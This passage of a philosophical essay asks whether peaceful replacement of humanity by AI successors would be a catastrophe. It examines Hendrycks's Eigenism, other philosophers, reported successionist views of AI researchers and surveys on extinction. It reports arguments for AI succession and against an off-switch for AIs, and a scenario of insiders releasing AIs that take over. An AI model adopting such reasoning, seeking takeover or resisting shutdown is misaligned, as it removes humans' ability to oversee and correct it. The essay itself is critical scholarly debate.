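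The comparison is also unfair to the distant human, because the model exists now. Successors alive in 10,000 years would have been made by other AIs, after a chain of generations that might be much longer than 400, and they too might have forgotten English and *Hamlet*. Their advantages in culture and upbringing could therefore be temporary, while the human would still have a human body and a line of human parents. A loyalist who worries about this has a stronger objection to distant successors than to the first ones.

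### Alexander's conditions for a successor

Instead of asking what AI successors would inherit, the blogger Scott Alexander asks what they would have to be like. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he describes one future in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly, and another in which an unconscious machine kills everybody in order to turn the galaxy into paperclips. He expects the default outcome to lie somewhere in between. Whether he would call it catastrophic depends on several conditions, most of which the successors in the peaceful scenario meet:

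- Consciousness: Alexander thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe. The peaceful scenario assumes that the successors have it, but he isn't confident that AIs in general would, since only a few kinds of information processing may be conscious.
- Individuality: he would accept AIs more readily if they were clearly distinct individuals. Successors who fall in love and argue with one another meet this condition, while millions of instances of one model might work more like a hive mind.
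- Art, science and philosophy: almost any goal gives an AI a use for physics, but not for music, which may be a by-product of how human brains work. Successors who write novels and argue about mathematics pass, though selection for efficiency could remove these interests later.
- Merging with humans: Alexander is fairly sure this won't happen by default, so the successors would probably not be part human. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines playing alone, but now the human adds nothing.
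- No force: he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force. The peaceful scenario passes, unless the successors got their way by manipulation.

Someone who cares only about well-being might reject the condition about art, because it seems snobbish to discount minds that get their joy from something else. Alexander might answer that a future of contented minds with no curiosity would have lost something, even if none of them cared. This disagreement is about what makes a life good and has little to do with species, since humans could also fail the condition by giving up art and spending their days in a pleasant stupor.

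Alexander admits that some resistance would remain even if AIs met every condition. He imagines scientists detecting a fleet of aliens who are more advanced than us, presumably conscious, and on their way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. He thinks even people who are happy to see AI succeed humanity would want to defeat the aliens. He doesn't think resisting would be speciesist, any more than Native Americans were racist to resist English colonists. He thinks the aliens are in the wrong because they violate rights to life, liberty and property.

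If that explanation is right, the objection does not apply to peaceful replacement, which violates nobody's rights. So Alexander's conditions are good reasons to be careful about what kind of AI to build, but a loyalist could still want the future to be human even if a successor met all of them.

### Parental duties to artificial children

Parents also have duties to their children. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that people who created an AI with humanlike capacities would owe it more than they owe a human stranger. They imagine the owner of such a robot deciding to spend the money for its upkeep on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, the owner tells it to be grateful for having lived at all. Most people would find this outrageous, just as they would if parents said it to a child before killing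 her. Schwitzgebel and Garza think a maker's duties resemble those of a parent to a child, or a god to its creatures, because the maker is responsible for the being's existence and for much of its character and prospects.

This counts strongly against Moravec's plan to keep superior machines in bondage, even if they enjoyed it. It doesn't follow, though, that humanity should make way for them. Parents have to feed and educate their children and then let them lead their own lives, but they don't usually have to stop having other children or leave everything to whichever child would benefit most. So if humans have both human and artificial children, their duty to the artificial ones doesn't require them to stop having human ones.

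Blackwell's summary of Moravec's later book *Robot* says that because intelligent machines will be our children, we will want them to outdistance us. Many parents want their children to surpass them, but a mother who is proud that her daughter runs faster than she does doesn't conclude that she herself should disappear. Parents need to make way partly because they grow old and die whatever their children are like, whereas humanity has no natural lifespan that requires it to make way. Moravec's reply that no species lasts forever is true, but it doesn't give humans a reason to die out sooner.

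It is also unclear who the parents would be. A couple's neighbours don't become parents when the couple have a child. Likewise, the special duties of creators would seem to fall mainly on the companies that build AIs and perhaps the governments that allow it. A farmer in Malawi who had no say might owe conscious AIs only what she owes any other stranger. Millions of people wrote the text that models learn from, but most of them weren't trying to bring anyone into existence.

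Schwitzgebel and Garza's view may help the loyalist before any successors exist. Responsible people don't have more children than they can look after. If every copy of an AI had a child's claim to support, that would strengthen the philosopher Nicholas Agar's reason not to create beings with strong claims on humans. Once the successors existed, however, their makers could not use the burden of supporting them as an excuse for neglect.

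### Agar on gradual change and sudden replacement

Moravec expected some humans to become machines. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, he said that human brains evolved for tribal villages, not cities of millions, and that people could either change themselves or build "robot children" suited to the new conditions. In his 1994 paper, he treated humanity producing a worthy successor and humanity transforming itself as two descriptions of the same future.

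In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar opposed even self-transformation. Hughes, whom Agar criticised, summarises the argument in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026). Agar calls his view species-relativism. He argues that people's values depend on who they are, so they have no reason to want experiences or capacities that would turn them into something else. He also argues that radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from ours, and that even if they meant well, we would be living under a power we couldn't understand. He concludes that nothing obliges us to create beings who would replace or govern us.

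Agar's species-relativism gives the loyalist a new answer to Shiller's question about what humans have that a well-designed successor would lack. She doesn't have to name anything. A marathon is worth running for people who find it hard, and a being who could run one effortlessly would have no reason to envy them. But it would be strange to tell human runners that their achievement is worthless because other beings could do better. If some goods are like this, humans can rightly care about them without thinking that everyone should. This supports humans who want to carry on, but it gives an impartial observer no reason to agree that the successors' future would be worse.

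Hughes thinks Agar's argument against human enhancement is weak when the enhancement is gradual and democratic, but strong when applied to companies building completely alien machine minds. The difference matters because gradual change can preserve the ties between generations. People whose bodies and minds changed a little in each generation would know their parents, learn their languages and have a say in what changed next.

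But small changes add up. If each generation keeps 99 per cent of whatever matters about the one before, only about 2 per cent of the original will remain after 400 generations. The result might be as different from us as any machine, though nobody along the way would have had much reason to object. Agar could say that this is why people should refuse the early steps. A loyalist could instead say that how the change happens matters, as it does with languages. Latin slowly became Italian, and few people regard that as the death of Latin in the way they would if conquerors had forbidden everyone to speak it.

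If it matters how a change happens, it matters for artificial successors too. Succession by AIs that had developed alongside humans for centuries might be closer to a gradual change than to a replacement, provided that people had influenced what the AIs became. It would then resemble the slow merging of cultures that Altshuler describes, and Hughes's distinction between humans and machines would seem to be one of degree.

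In his 1994 paper, Moravec proposed that people who turn themselves into robots would give up their vote, their income and their legal standing as humans, and would have to leave Earth. In return they would receive money for a homestead in space. A person could perhaps also leave behind a copy of herself, modified so that it preferred to stay. Others expect a more comfortable transition. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports that a host at a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests they were the last generation who would need to think about having biological children, because people could upload their minds to computers instead. Whether that would continue humanity or end it depends on whether people survive being uploaded.

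### Organisms, minds and patterns

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, argues that people who warn about human extinction need to settle whether each of us is a living organism or a mind, because the answer affects which futures count as extinction. An uploaded mind might be one of us if we are minds, but not if we are organisms.

Animalism is the view that we are organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*. Taken strictly, it implies that humanity would end if our distant descendants evolved into a new species, even if they still read our books and spoke some of our languages. Sauchelli therefore considers a wider version that includes any organism related to *Homo sapiens* in the right way. This version still excludes machines. If environmental damage forced people to replace everything except their brains with artificial parts, even this version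 would imply that humanity had gone extinct, because the organisms would be gone, though many people would think that humanity had survived.

The main alternative is the psychological approach, on which we are minds or selves. It fits the common intuition that if surgeons put your brain into another body, you would go with it. Some of its supporters think that minds like ours need a biological brain. Others are functionalists, who think that mental states depend on how a system works, not what it is made of. Sauchelli says that on the functionalist version, conscious AIs with the right kind of continuity might count as some of us. A person could also be a pattern of memories, habits and values, which others might carry on in part. Moravec's hope that people could move into computers seems to rely on a view like this.

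| What we are | Artificial successors replace humans | Everyone uploads their mind | Descendants evolve into a new species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms of the species *Homo sapiens* | Humanity ends | Humanity ends | Humanity ends |
| Organisms related to *Homo sapiens* in the right way | Humanity ends | Humanity ends | Humanity survives |
| Minds that need a biological brain | Humanity ends | Humanity ends | Humanity survives if their minds are like ours |
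| Minds that could run on anything | Humanity may survive | Humanity survives | Humanity survives if their minds are like ours |
| Patterns that others can carry on | Humanity survives as far as the successors carry on its patterns | Humanity survives | Humanity survives as far as its patterns do |

Sauchelli doesn't choose among these theories, but doubts that any current AI system could be one of us, mainly because digital systems may be incapable of the right kind of consciousness. The peaceful scenario assumes this doubt is mistaken, and on that assumption functionalism is the theory most favourable to the successors.

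Yet functionalism can't make successors human by itself. Williams's visitors have minds too, so if having a mind were enough to be one of us, humanity would survive on their planet even if everyone on Earth died, which would reassure hardly anyone. A theory of what each of us is can rule out a successor as one of us, but to include it we also need to know how it is related to us. An uploaded person is obviously related to humanity, since she remembers being human. A new mind that has never been anyone else would need a tie of descent, upbringing or culture, as a human baby does.

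The theories also can't explain why it matters whether "we" survive. Finneron-Burns counts human bodies as part of humanity because they may matter to humans. Sauchelli is unconvinced, and thinks there should be a strong enough reason why bodily kinship matters before anyone bases policy on it. A loyalist could answer that people seldom have a reason to care about a sister beyond the fact that she is their sister. But most people grew up with their sisters, and someone who discovered at sixty that she had a sister might reasonably wonder how much she owed her. The last humans would have grown up with their artificial successors, but would never have met humans born 10,000 years later.

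## Hendrycks's formula for partial concern

If a person is a pattern of memories, habits and values, other people may already carry part of her. A husband of forty years remembers conversations that nobody else heard, and a daughter may have her mother's temper and her way of telling a joke. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, turns this idea into a formula in *Eigenism* (2026). To judge an outcome, he argues, an agent should take each being's well-being, *w*, and multiply it by the being's connectedness, *c*, which is the share of the agent's own pattern that the being carries. The agent then adds up the results:

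*S* = Σ *c* × *w*

Hendrycks begins with AI systems. People can copy, pause and merge them, so it is hard to say what would count as an AI's own survival. He then extends the formula to humans, where it implies that partiality reflects accurate self-knowledge rather than bias. On this view, a parent who saves their own child from a fire instead of two strangers is looking after someone who carries much of the parent's pattern.

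In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), which recommends Eigenism over utilitarianism, Hendrycks also writes that Eigenism "does not recommend replacing humans". Unlike Williams's question about which side one is on, Hendrycks's formula lets us calculate how much better the successors' lives would have to be for Eigenism to recommend replacement.

### Splitting the credit for what people share

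Hendrycks measures connectedness as shared information. When several beings carry the same part of the agent's pattern, they split the credit for it equally. This rule comes from the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a team's gains among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could join. If three people know the same song, the first to join adds it and the others add nothing. Each person is first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

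Suppose Rosa's pattern contains 100 units of information. Only she has 40 of them. Another 30 are memories that only she and her husband Paul have, and the last 30 are things like language and general knowledge that a stranger, Carl, also has.

| | Only Rosa carries (40) | Rosa and Paul carry (30) | All three carry (30) | Connectedness to Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 40 | 15 | 10 | 0.65 |
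| Paul | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |

Rosa should then give up one unit of her own well-being if Paul would gain more than 2.6 units from it, or if Carl would gain more than 6.5.

Under Hendrycks's formula, an AI that makes 1,000 identical copies of itself does not multiply its importance, because each copy gets a thousandth of the credit. Hendrycks compares deleting the spare copies to closing browser tabs. Ordinary measures of information would give random noise a high score because it is hard to predict, so he suggests counting only organised structure.

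Egoism and utilitarianism are the two extreme settings of the weights. If Rosa has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0, *S* is her own well-being. If each of *N* beings has the same weight, 1/*N*, *S* is their average well-being. The average rises and falls with the total while *N* stays fixed, but may not when new beings arrive and each weight shrinks.

Before he wrote about the collective afterlife, Scheffler proposed a compromise in which people may give extra weight to their own projects. Hendrycks approximates it by counting everyone once and the agent many more times. He thinks partial concern is the ideal, so he believes Scheffler was wrong to treat it as a concession. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein points out that the formula conflicts with the common view that helping strangers a great deal is good but optional.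 On the formula, Rosa would be acting wrongly if she gave up one unit so that Carl could gain six. It therefore contains no options in Lange's sense, and humans would be required either to resist replacement or to go along with it, depending on which the formula favours.

### Adding a hundred trillion barely happy minds

For public officials, Hendrycks replaces the individual's pattern in his formula with the community's, which consists of its laws, shared memories, mutual trust and local history. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital utility monster that feels thousands of times more pleasure than any human. A utilitarian would say yes if the monster's pleasure exceeded the residents' loss. Hendrycks says no, because the monster has no connection to Chicago and the mayor's job is to look after the city.

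He then turns to a puzzle that Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If only total well-being counts, then for any population of people with wonderful lives, there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living, provided that it is large enough. In Hendrycks's version, a billion flourishing humans compete with a hundred trillion AIs who would only just prefer to stay switched on. His answer is a short derivation in the appendix:

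1. A community has *N* members with high well-being. It considers adding *M* newcomers whose well-being is barely above zero.
2. The newcomers have no history with the community, so they carry only the generic part of its pattern, such as common knowledge and a shared language. Call this fraction *G*.
3. The existing members carry the generic part too, so *N* + *M* beings now split the credit for it, and each gets *G*/(*N* + *M*).
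4. Together the newcomers get *G* × *M*/(*N* + *M*), which can never exceed *G*, however many of them there are.
5. The existing members lose exactly the credit that the newcomers gain, so *S* changes by *G* × *M*/(*N* + *M*) × (newcomers' well-being − members' well-being).

The change is negative because the newcomers are worse off than the members. Suppose the billion humans each have a well-being of 10, the hundred trillion AIs each have 0.1, and *G* is 0.2. The utilitarian total rises from 10 billion to about 10 trillion, but *S* falls from 10 to about 8, because a fifth of the community's pattern is now held almost entirely by minds that are barely happy.

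The derivation is sound if we accept the formula. But its result depends little on whether the newcomers' lives are barely worth living, since any newcomers who are worse off than the members lower the total. As Adelstein points out, the formula therefore implies that it can be bad to make everyone better off and add some happy people. If the members rise from 10 to 11 and a vast number of newcomers are added at 5, *S* falls from 10 to 9.8.

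In Adelstein's other example, everyone is miserable. If the members are at −10 and the newcomers are at −8, adding billions of newcomers raises the total to −9.6. These are familiar objections to judging the world by its average well-being, and he thinks these results are worse than the conclusion Hendrycks set out to avoid.

### Replacement by successors who live better

The derivation also leaves out replacement, because no group in it dies out. Hendrycks does not work through the case that matters most here, in which the successors are happier than the humans, but his formula is enough to do so. The calculations below extend the paper and do not appear in it.

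If the hundred trillion newcomers have a well-being of 20 instead of 0.1, step 5 changes sign, and *S* rises from 10 to about 12. So adding flourishing successors who live alongside humans is an improvement by this formula, even if those successors are strangers.

Suppose the successors replace everyone. Before the change, humans carry the community's whole pattern between them, so *S* equals their well-being. Afterwards the successors carry a fraction *g* of it, so *S* equals *g* times their well-being. *S* falls only if the successors' well-being is less than 1/*g* times that of humans. Successors that carry half of the pattern must be twice as well off as humans to make up for the loss, and successors that carry a tenth of it must be ten times as well off.

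The number of successors doesn't matter, because they split the same credit however many there are. A single successor would count as much as a trillion together if it carried the same part of the pattern and was equally happy. This is odd, but it removes the most common argument for replacement, which is that the same resources could support far more digital minds than humans.

The successors' greater happiness still affects *S*. In Hong's example, each digital mind has 100 times as much well-being as a human, so replacement would raise *S* if the digital minds carried more than 1 per cent of humanity's pattern. Minds that spoke a human language and had read some human books might carry that much.

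Even this threshold is too generous to humanity, because human descendants would lose some of the pattern as well. Hendrycks thinks connectedness falls with every generation, and uses this to explain why people need not sacrifice the present for the sake of beings a million years from now. If human descendants kept a fraction *h* of today's pattern, the successors would have to be only *h*/*g* times as well off:

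| Share of today's pattern that successors carry | Well-being they need if human descendants keep all of it | Well-being they need if human descendants keep half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100 times the human level | 50 times |
| 10 per cent | 10 times | 5 times |
| 50 per cent | 2 times | the same |
| 90 per cent | 1.1 times | 0.6 times |

These figures compare the two futures at a single moment. Hendrycks adds up connected well-being over time, so a civilisation that lasted much longer would also have an advantage, though that advantage would shrink as the pattern faded.

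Almost everything therefore depends on *g*. Hendrycks says that generic AIs, mass-produced by companies, would share almost none of our history, projects or relationships. That is plausible for billions of agents that arrive within a few years, and in that case the formula is a strong objection.

But in the peaceful scenario, the last human generations raise their AI successors, which is close to what Hendrycks recommends. He wants AIs to enter society through particular roles, build up local histories and form lasting relationships, and he would restrict their autonomy until they have. The more closely humans followed this advice, the larger *g* would be, and the weaker the formula's case against letting AIs take over completely.

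Successors could also raise *g* by keeping good records. A machine that had stored every surviving letter and diary might share more information with humanity's pattern than a human great-grandchild who had never read any of them. Hendrycks imagines future communities using such archives to reconstruct people who have died. He says this is not a proposal to replace embodied human life, because a living being is the densest carrier of its own pattern. That is a reason to look after living people, but in the peaceful scenario they are already well looked after, and the formula has no separate term for having a human body.

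Still, Hendrycks's view helps the loyalist answer Shiller's argument from the ruined climate. It can explain what is wrong with ruining the climate without implying that humanity should be replaced by happier minds. On his view, the people of 2200 matter to us because they continue a pattern we already belong to, whichever individuals they turn out to be. Beings who continued none of that pattern would not matter to us in this way.

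### An AI companion and eight billion strangers

Hendrycks also estimates the weights for a typical person. He starts from the experiences two people share, such as private conversations, household life and joint projects, and weights each by how long it lasted, how quickly people forget it and how few others share it. He then splits the credit as in Rosa's case.

| Being | Connectedness to the agent | Weight if a foreign stranger counts as 1 |
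|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.577 | 916 billion |
| Spouse | 0.093 | 148 billion |
| Only child | 0.085 | 135 billion |
| Close AI companion | 0.070 | 111 billion |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 32 billion |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 6 billion |
| Stranger from the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 12 |
| Foreign stranger | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 |
| Non-human primate | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.1 |

The AI companion is an assistant that has shared much of the person's life. Hendrycks assumes for illustration that it is sentient, since otherwise its weight would be zero. It counts for three and a half times as much as a best friend and about 110 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. Under the formula, giving the companion one unit of well-being would count for about fourteen times as much as giving one unit to each of the 7.8 billion foreigners, whose weights add up to only 0.0049.

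It is hard to call Hendrycks's formula loyalty to humanity. It gives some weight to being human, because humans have more in common with one another than with other primates, and a foreign stranger counts for about ten times as much as an ape or a monkey. But the family dog counts for about six billion times as much as the stranger, because the formula gives far more weight to a shared life, which an artificial mind can also have.

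The table is particularly awkward for a loyalist in the peaceful scenario, where some couples bring up an artificial mind instead of a child. It gives an only child a connectedness of 0.085 and an AI companion 0.070. With the companion's connectedness, an artificial child would need to be only about 1.2 times as well off as a human child for the formula to favour it. Successors of the kind Shiller describes would easily be that well off. Humanity could therefore end through choices that each couple's own weights supported, without anyone having ranked humanity below anything else.

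The community version comes closer to loyalty because it protects a whole society's history, not just one person's circle. But AIs can also join the community, so this version resembles loyalty to a language more than loyalty to a species. Like Frick's view, it gives people little reason to increase their numbers.

The weights in the formula depend on who is judging, so the successors would have their own. Hendrycks hopes to use this through what he calls identity engineering. A model that serves hundreds of millions of people identically is not closely connected to any of them, and would lose nothing of itself by destroying them. An AI that shared a private history with one family would have a reason of its own to protect that family. If this worked, successors might not want to outlive humanity. But it relies on the AIs' loyalty to particular humans. After the last human died, her AI companion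 would have no reason to want more humans unless it had come to care about them too.

### Adelstein's objections and Hendrycks's replies

Adelstein thinks Eigenism goes wrong at the start, because similarity is not what matters. He says that if two strangers differed only in that one shared his favourite colour, it would be crazy to care more about that one. Nor should we care more about an alien species with two limbs than about an equally happy one with three, just because having two limbs makes their minds more like ours. He adds that if a stranger's child resembled you more than your own child did, the formula would imply that you should save the stranger's child.

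Part of this objection does not apply to Hendrycks's formula. He gives most of the credit to rare information, so a favourite colour that millions of people share counts for almost nothing, and a stranger's child does not share your memories of your kitchen. He also says that traits like race provide only negligible reasons for concern, but Adelstein answers that they should provide none. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion of Hendrycks's essay, raises a similar worry about sex, nationality and species, and finds it repugnant that the family dog should get about three-quarters of the weight of all foreign strangers combined.

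Babies are a harder case for Hendrycks. The six-month-old in the burning building remembers almost nothing of its parents' lives, and Adelstein asks what it shares with them. If the answer is genes, an adopted baby would count for much less. Most people would reject this, which suggests that parents' reasons to care about a child do not depend on how much the child already has in common with them.

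Adelstein also objects to the reason the formula gives for caring about others. He thinks a man should help his wife for her sake, not because she is partly him. If we discovered that each person was an indivisible soul, Eigenism would seem to imply that people should care only about themselves. Hendrycks can reply that his formula counts the wife's well-being directly, whereas an egoist counts only the effect on the husband. But the formula counts her well-being because she carries her husband's pattern, and Keller's father isn't thinking of anything like that when he sits up with his sick daughter.

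The rule about splitting credit leads to worse results. Suppose someone is torturing Bob and then creates a million copies of him who suffer in the same way. Since the copies split Bob's weight, the formula does not treat this as any worse. Adelstein adds that if the universe is infinite and contains endless copies of the Earth, the formula makes everyone here redundant, so they hardly matter. Hendrycks counts it as an advantage that infinite populations cannot produce infinite value, but he has no comparable answer to the Bob case.

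Hendrycks says that splitting the credit is not essential to Eigenism, so he could drop the rule, but his derivation against the Repugnant Conclusion depends on it. Without splitting, each of the hundred trillion newcomers would keep full credit for the generic part of the pattern, and together they would again outweigh the billion humans. Anyone who wants the formula to keep large numbers from dominating has to accept something like its verdict on Bob.

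In an appendix, Hendrycks offers an optional safeguard for people whom nobody could replace. He passes each person's well-being, *w*, through a function, which for an irreplaceable person can be the logarithm ln(*w*). If death counts as zero well-being, the logarithm falls to minus infinity there, so no gain to others could justify sacrificing that person. But when he extends the function to cover suffering, he changes it to ln(*w* + 1), which is zero at death, so a large enough gain to others could outweigh that person's life.

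Finally, Adelstein finds it absurd how far the agent outweighs everyone else. He puts the ratio between oneself and a foreign stranger at about 360 billion, a figure that probably comes from another version of the estimates. In the current table it is 0.577 ÷ (6.3 × 10⁻¹³), or about 916 billion. He objects that enjoying one meal would matter more than feeding everyone in India. With the current weights, the agent's enjoyment would matter more unless each of India's roughly 1.4 billion people gained about 650 times as much as the agent.

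Hendrycks describes the estimates as illustrative and says that some of the inputs are informed guesses. He also argues that strangers matter together even though each matters little, so it can be rational to accept some inconvenience for a policy that greatly improves millions of lives. But his own numbers make such a policy hard to justify. If it helped ten million foreigners, each would have to gain about 92,000 times what the agent lost. Even if it helped all 7.8 billion, each would have to gain nearly 120 times as much. That might justify a small tax to prevent a famine, but not much more.

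His better reply is that our reasons not to harm strangers are much stronger than our reasons to help them. Everyone benefits from living where others condemn cruelty, and a person known to be cruel loses standing. He extends this to powerful AIs. Today's most advanced model will soon be obsolete, so an AI that discarded weaker partners would endorse a rule its own successors could apply to it. This gives AIs a reason to treat living humans well, but it does not count against a replacement in which everyone is treated well until the last human dies.

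## What AI researchers and the public think about replacement

Williams argues that human beings matter to us, and Scheffler describes how we would feel if we learned that nobody would outlive us, but neither surveyed people's views. Some people who build AI say they don't share this loyalty to humanity, and psychologists have begun to ask the public how bad human extinction would be. If the loyalty rests on what people care about, it matters how many of them care and what exactly they care about.

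### AI researchers who welcome a successor

In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to letting digital minds take over. Sigal Samuel recounts the quarrel in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). AI Frontiers also attributes to Page the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step". Both accounts are second-hand. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander bet that even Page, an AI enthusiast, would support "Team Human" against a hostile alien fleet.

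Richard Sutton, who in 2025 won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has publicly defended succession, calling it inevitable and saying that "we should not resist succession". He has also said that human extinction would be acceptable if humans really were holding the universe back. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. The comparison with children does little to support his view, because parents who would never want such a button would still object if the child tried to kill them.

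In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. He wants to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe and says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Taken literally, this goal would favour an unfeeling intelligent successor as much as a happy one. But a commenter on *Why I am not a successionist* who had followed Verdon's reasoning thought that Verdon expected AIs to be sentient and would be unhappy with a future without sentient beings.

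In September 2025 Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. The organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, described consciousness as a flame and humanity as a torch that might not be its best carrier. Not everyone there was a successionist. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Some guests were transhumanists, who hope to change humanity and keep some version of it going.

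One guest, a researcher at a major AI company, told Samuel that it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human text. He seems to be loyal to that spirit rather than to humans themselves. Samuel answers the successionists much as Williams would, by saying that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to themselves. Faggella could agree and add that conscious successors would be valuable to themselves too.

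Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, and people who hold these views may have reasons to keep quiet. In 2025 Michael Druggan, who worked at Musk's xAI, posted accelerationist opinions on X. Shortly afterwards he said he no longer worked there because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". It is hard to know how many successionists there are if others are hiding their opinions.

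### Critch's estimates and the case against utilitarians

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, guesses that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior and the universe to be better as a result. He guesses that about another 5 per cent accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These figures don't come from a survey, and they presumably reflect the people he knows.

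The estimates appear in *Suicidal Compassion*, the September 2026 essay that recommends Hendrycks's Eigenism. It was published in AI Frontiers, a magazine run by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. *Suicidal Compassion* argues that utilitarians in AI companies are more dangerous than accelerationists because they have more influence and their view sounds kind. It calls this influence a severe "insider threat" and suggests that the US government could one day block it.

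Their evidence about particular people consists mostly of those people's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. These ties include marriages and a shared house. They concede that perhaps none of the people they name would endorse extinction, but they worry that these people may face a forced choice. If voters decided to keep humans in control of all aspects of society, a utilitarian who thought this would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness might be tempted to release AIs that could take over. That is possible, but being married to an effective altruist is poor evidence that someone would do it.

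*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a consistent utilitarian who cares about the long term would have no built-in preference for a future dominated by biological humans. It also says that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. A utilitarian would therefore count a violent takeover as a great harm, and would also have a strong reason not to risk replacement by successors that might feel nothing.

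The essay criticizes Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which leaves humans 0.01 per cent of resources, and compares it to a terrarium. It argues that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. That is probably true of strict total utilitarians. But calling the conclusion of Shiller's argument suicidal doesn't show which premise is false, and the argument can persuade people who are not utilitarians.

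Most public arguments about AI risk don't address whether humanity's replacement by flourishing AI successors would be a catastrophe. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from failures. Speakers left about 42 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed a guest who was privately content with extinction.

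### Panickssery's plain preference

In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), Nina Panickssery says successionists misunderstand their opponents. They usually ask her why moral value should depend on "biological meat-humans". She agrees that this would be hard to justify, but says she opposes succession because of a biologically hardwired preference for her own kind.

Panickssery would apparently accept some very strange descendants. If somebody uploaded her family to a computer and ran their lives and evolution at enormous speed, without errors, she thinks she might be content for the resulting people to repopulate the world. She would insist that every generation along the way had really lived, because she values her children for more than their capacity to produce grandchildren. She rejects a different kind of process, which she illustrates with chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat until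 the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

In the discussion below the essay, she compares her view to love of family. It would be odd for her to say that you should prefer her family to yours, but she expects most people to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, and to want the species to continue. My preference for my children can put me in competition with you, whereas two people who want humanity to survive want the same thing. If enough people wanted this, they could act together without agreeing on any theory of value.

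One reader objected that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. Another replied that such impulses interfere with our other goals in the modern world, but a preference for our own kind doesn't have to. The first reader answered that excluding sentient AIs would work against two of his other goals, more joy and more variety of thought. He was not a successionist, and before accepting any successor he would want to meet one and see whether it gave him the joy he feels when watching a child learn.

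Panickssery's preference has a biological origin, but so does parents' love for their children, and that isn't enough to discredit either. She also endorses her preference on reflection. A harder problem for her, raised in another comment, is that most people might come to think on reflection that deliberately having an unenhanced child was a form of abuse, because the child could have had a much better life. Her hope that others will help her prevent humanity's end would then fail, even if her own preference never changed.

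### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose there are three possibilities: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit was interested in which step down was worse. The step from 0 to 80 per cent adds far more deaths. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should think the step from 80 to 100 per cent is worse, because people could recover from the first catastrophe but not the second.

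The researchers put the choice to 1,251 British adults and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, randomly assigning each participant to one of five versions. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that survivors could go on to a long future. In a fourth, the researchers told participants that humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression unless everyone died. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which step from one outcome to the next was worse. The researchers also gave two of the versions to Oxford students.

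| Version | British adults who thought the last step was worse | US adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Kills people, but survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

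In the basic version, most people thought the first step was worse. Schubert and colleagues conclude that these participants were thinking about the victims. The sterility version comes closest to peaceful replacement because nobody in it dies early. In Torres's terms, it removes much of the harm of Going Extinct and leaves Being Extinct. In this version, twice as many British participants thought the last step was worse. Among Americans the share rose from 19 to 29 per cent, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

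The sterility version, however, doesn't test loyalty alone, because preventing most couples from having children does them terrible harm whatever happens to the species. No version includes successors either, so a participant who was horrified by universal sterility might have been grieving for humans in particular or for a world with nobody left in it.

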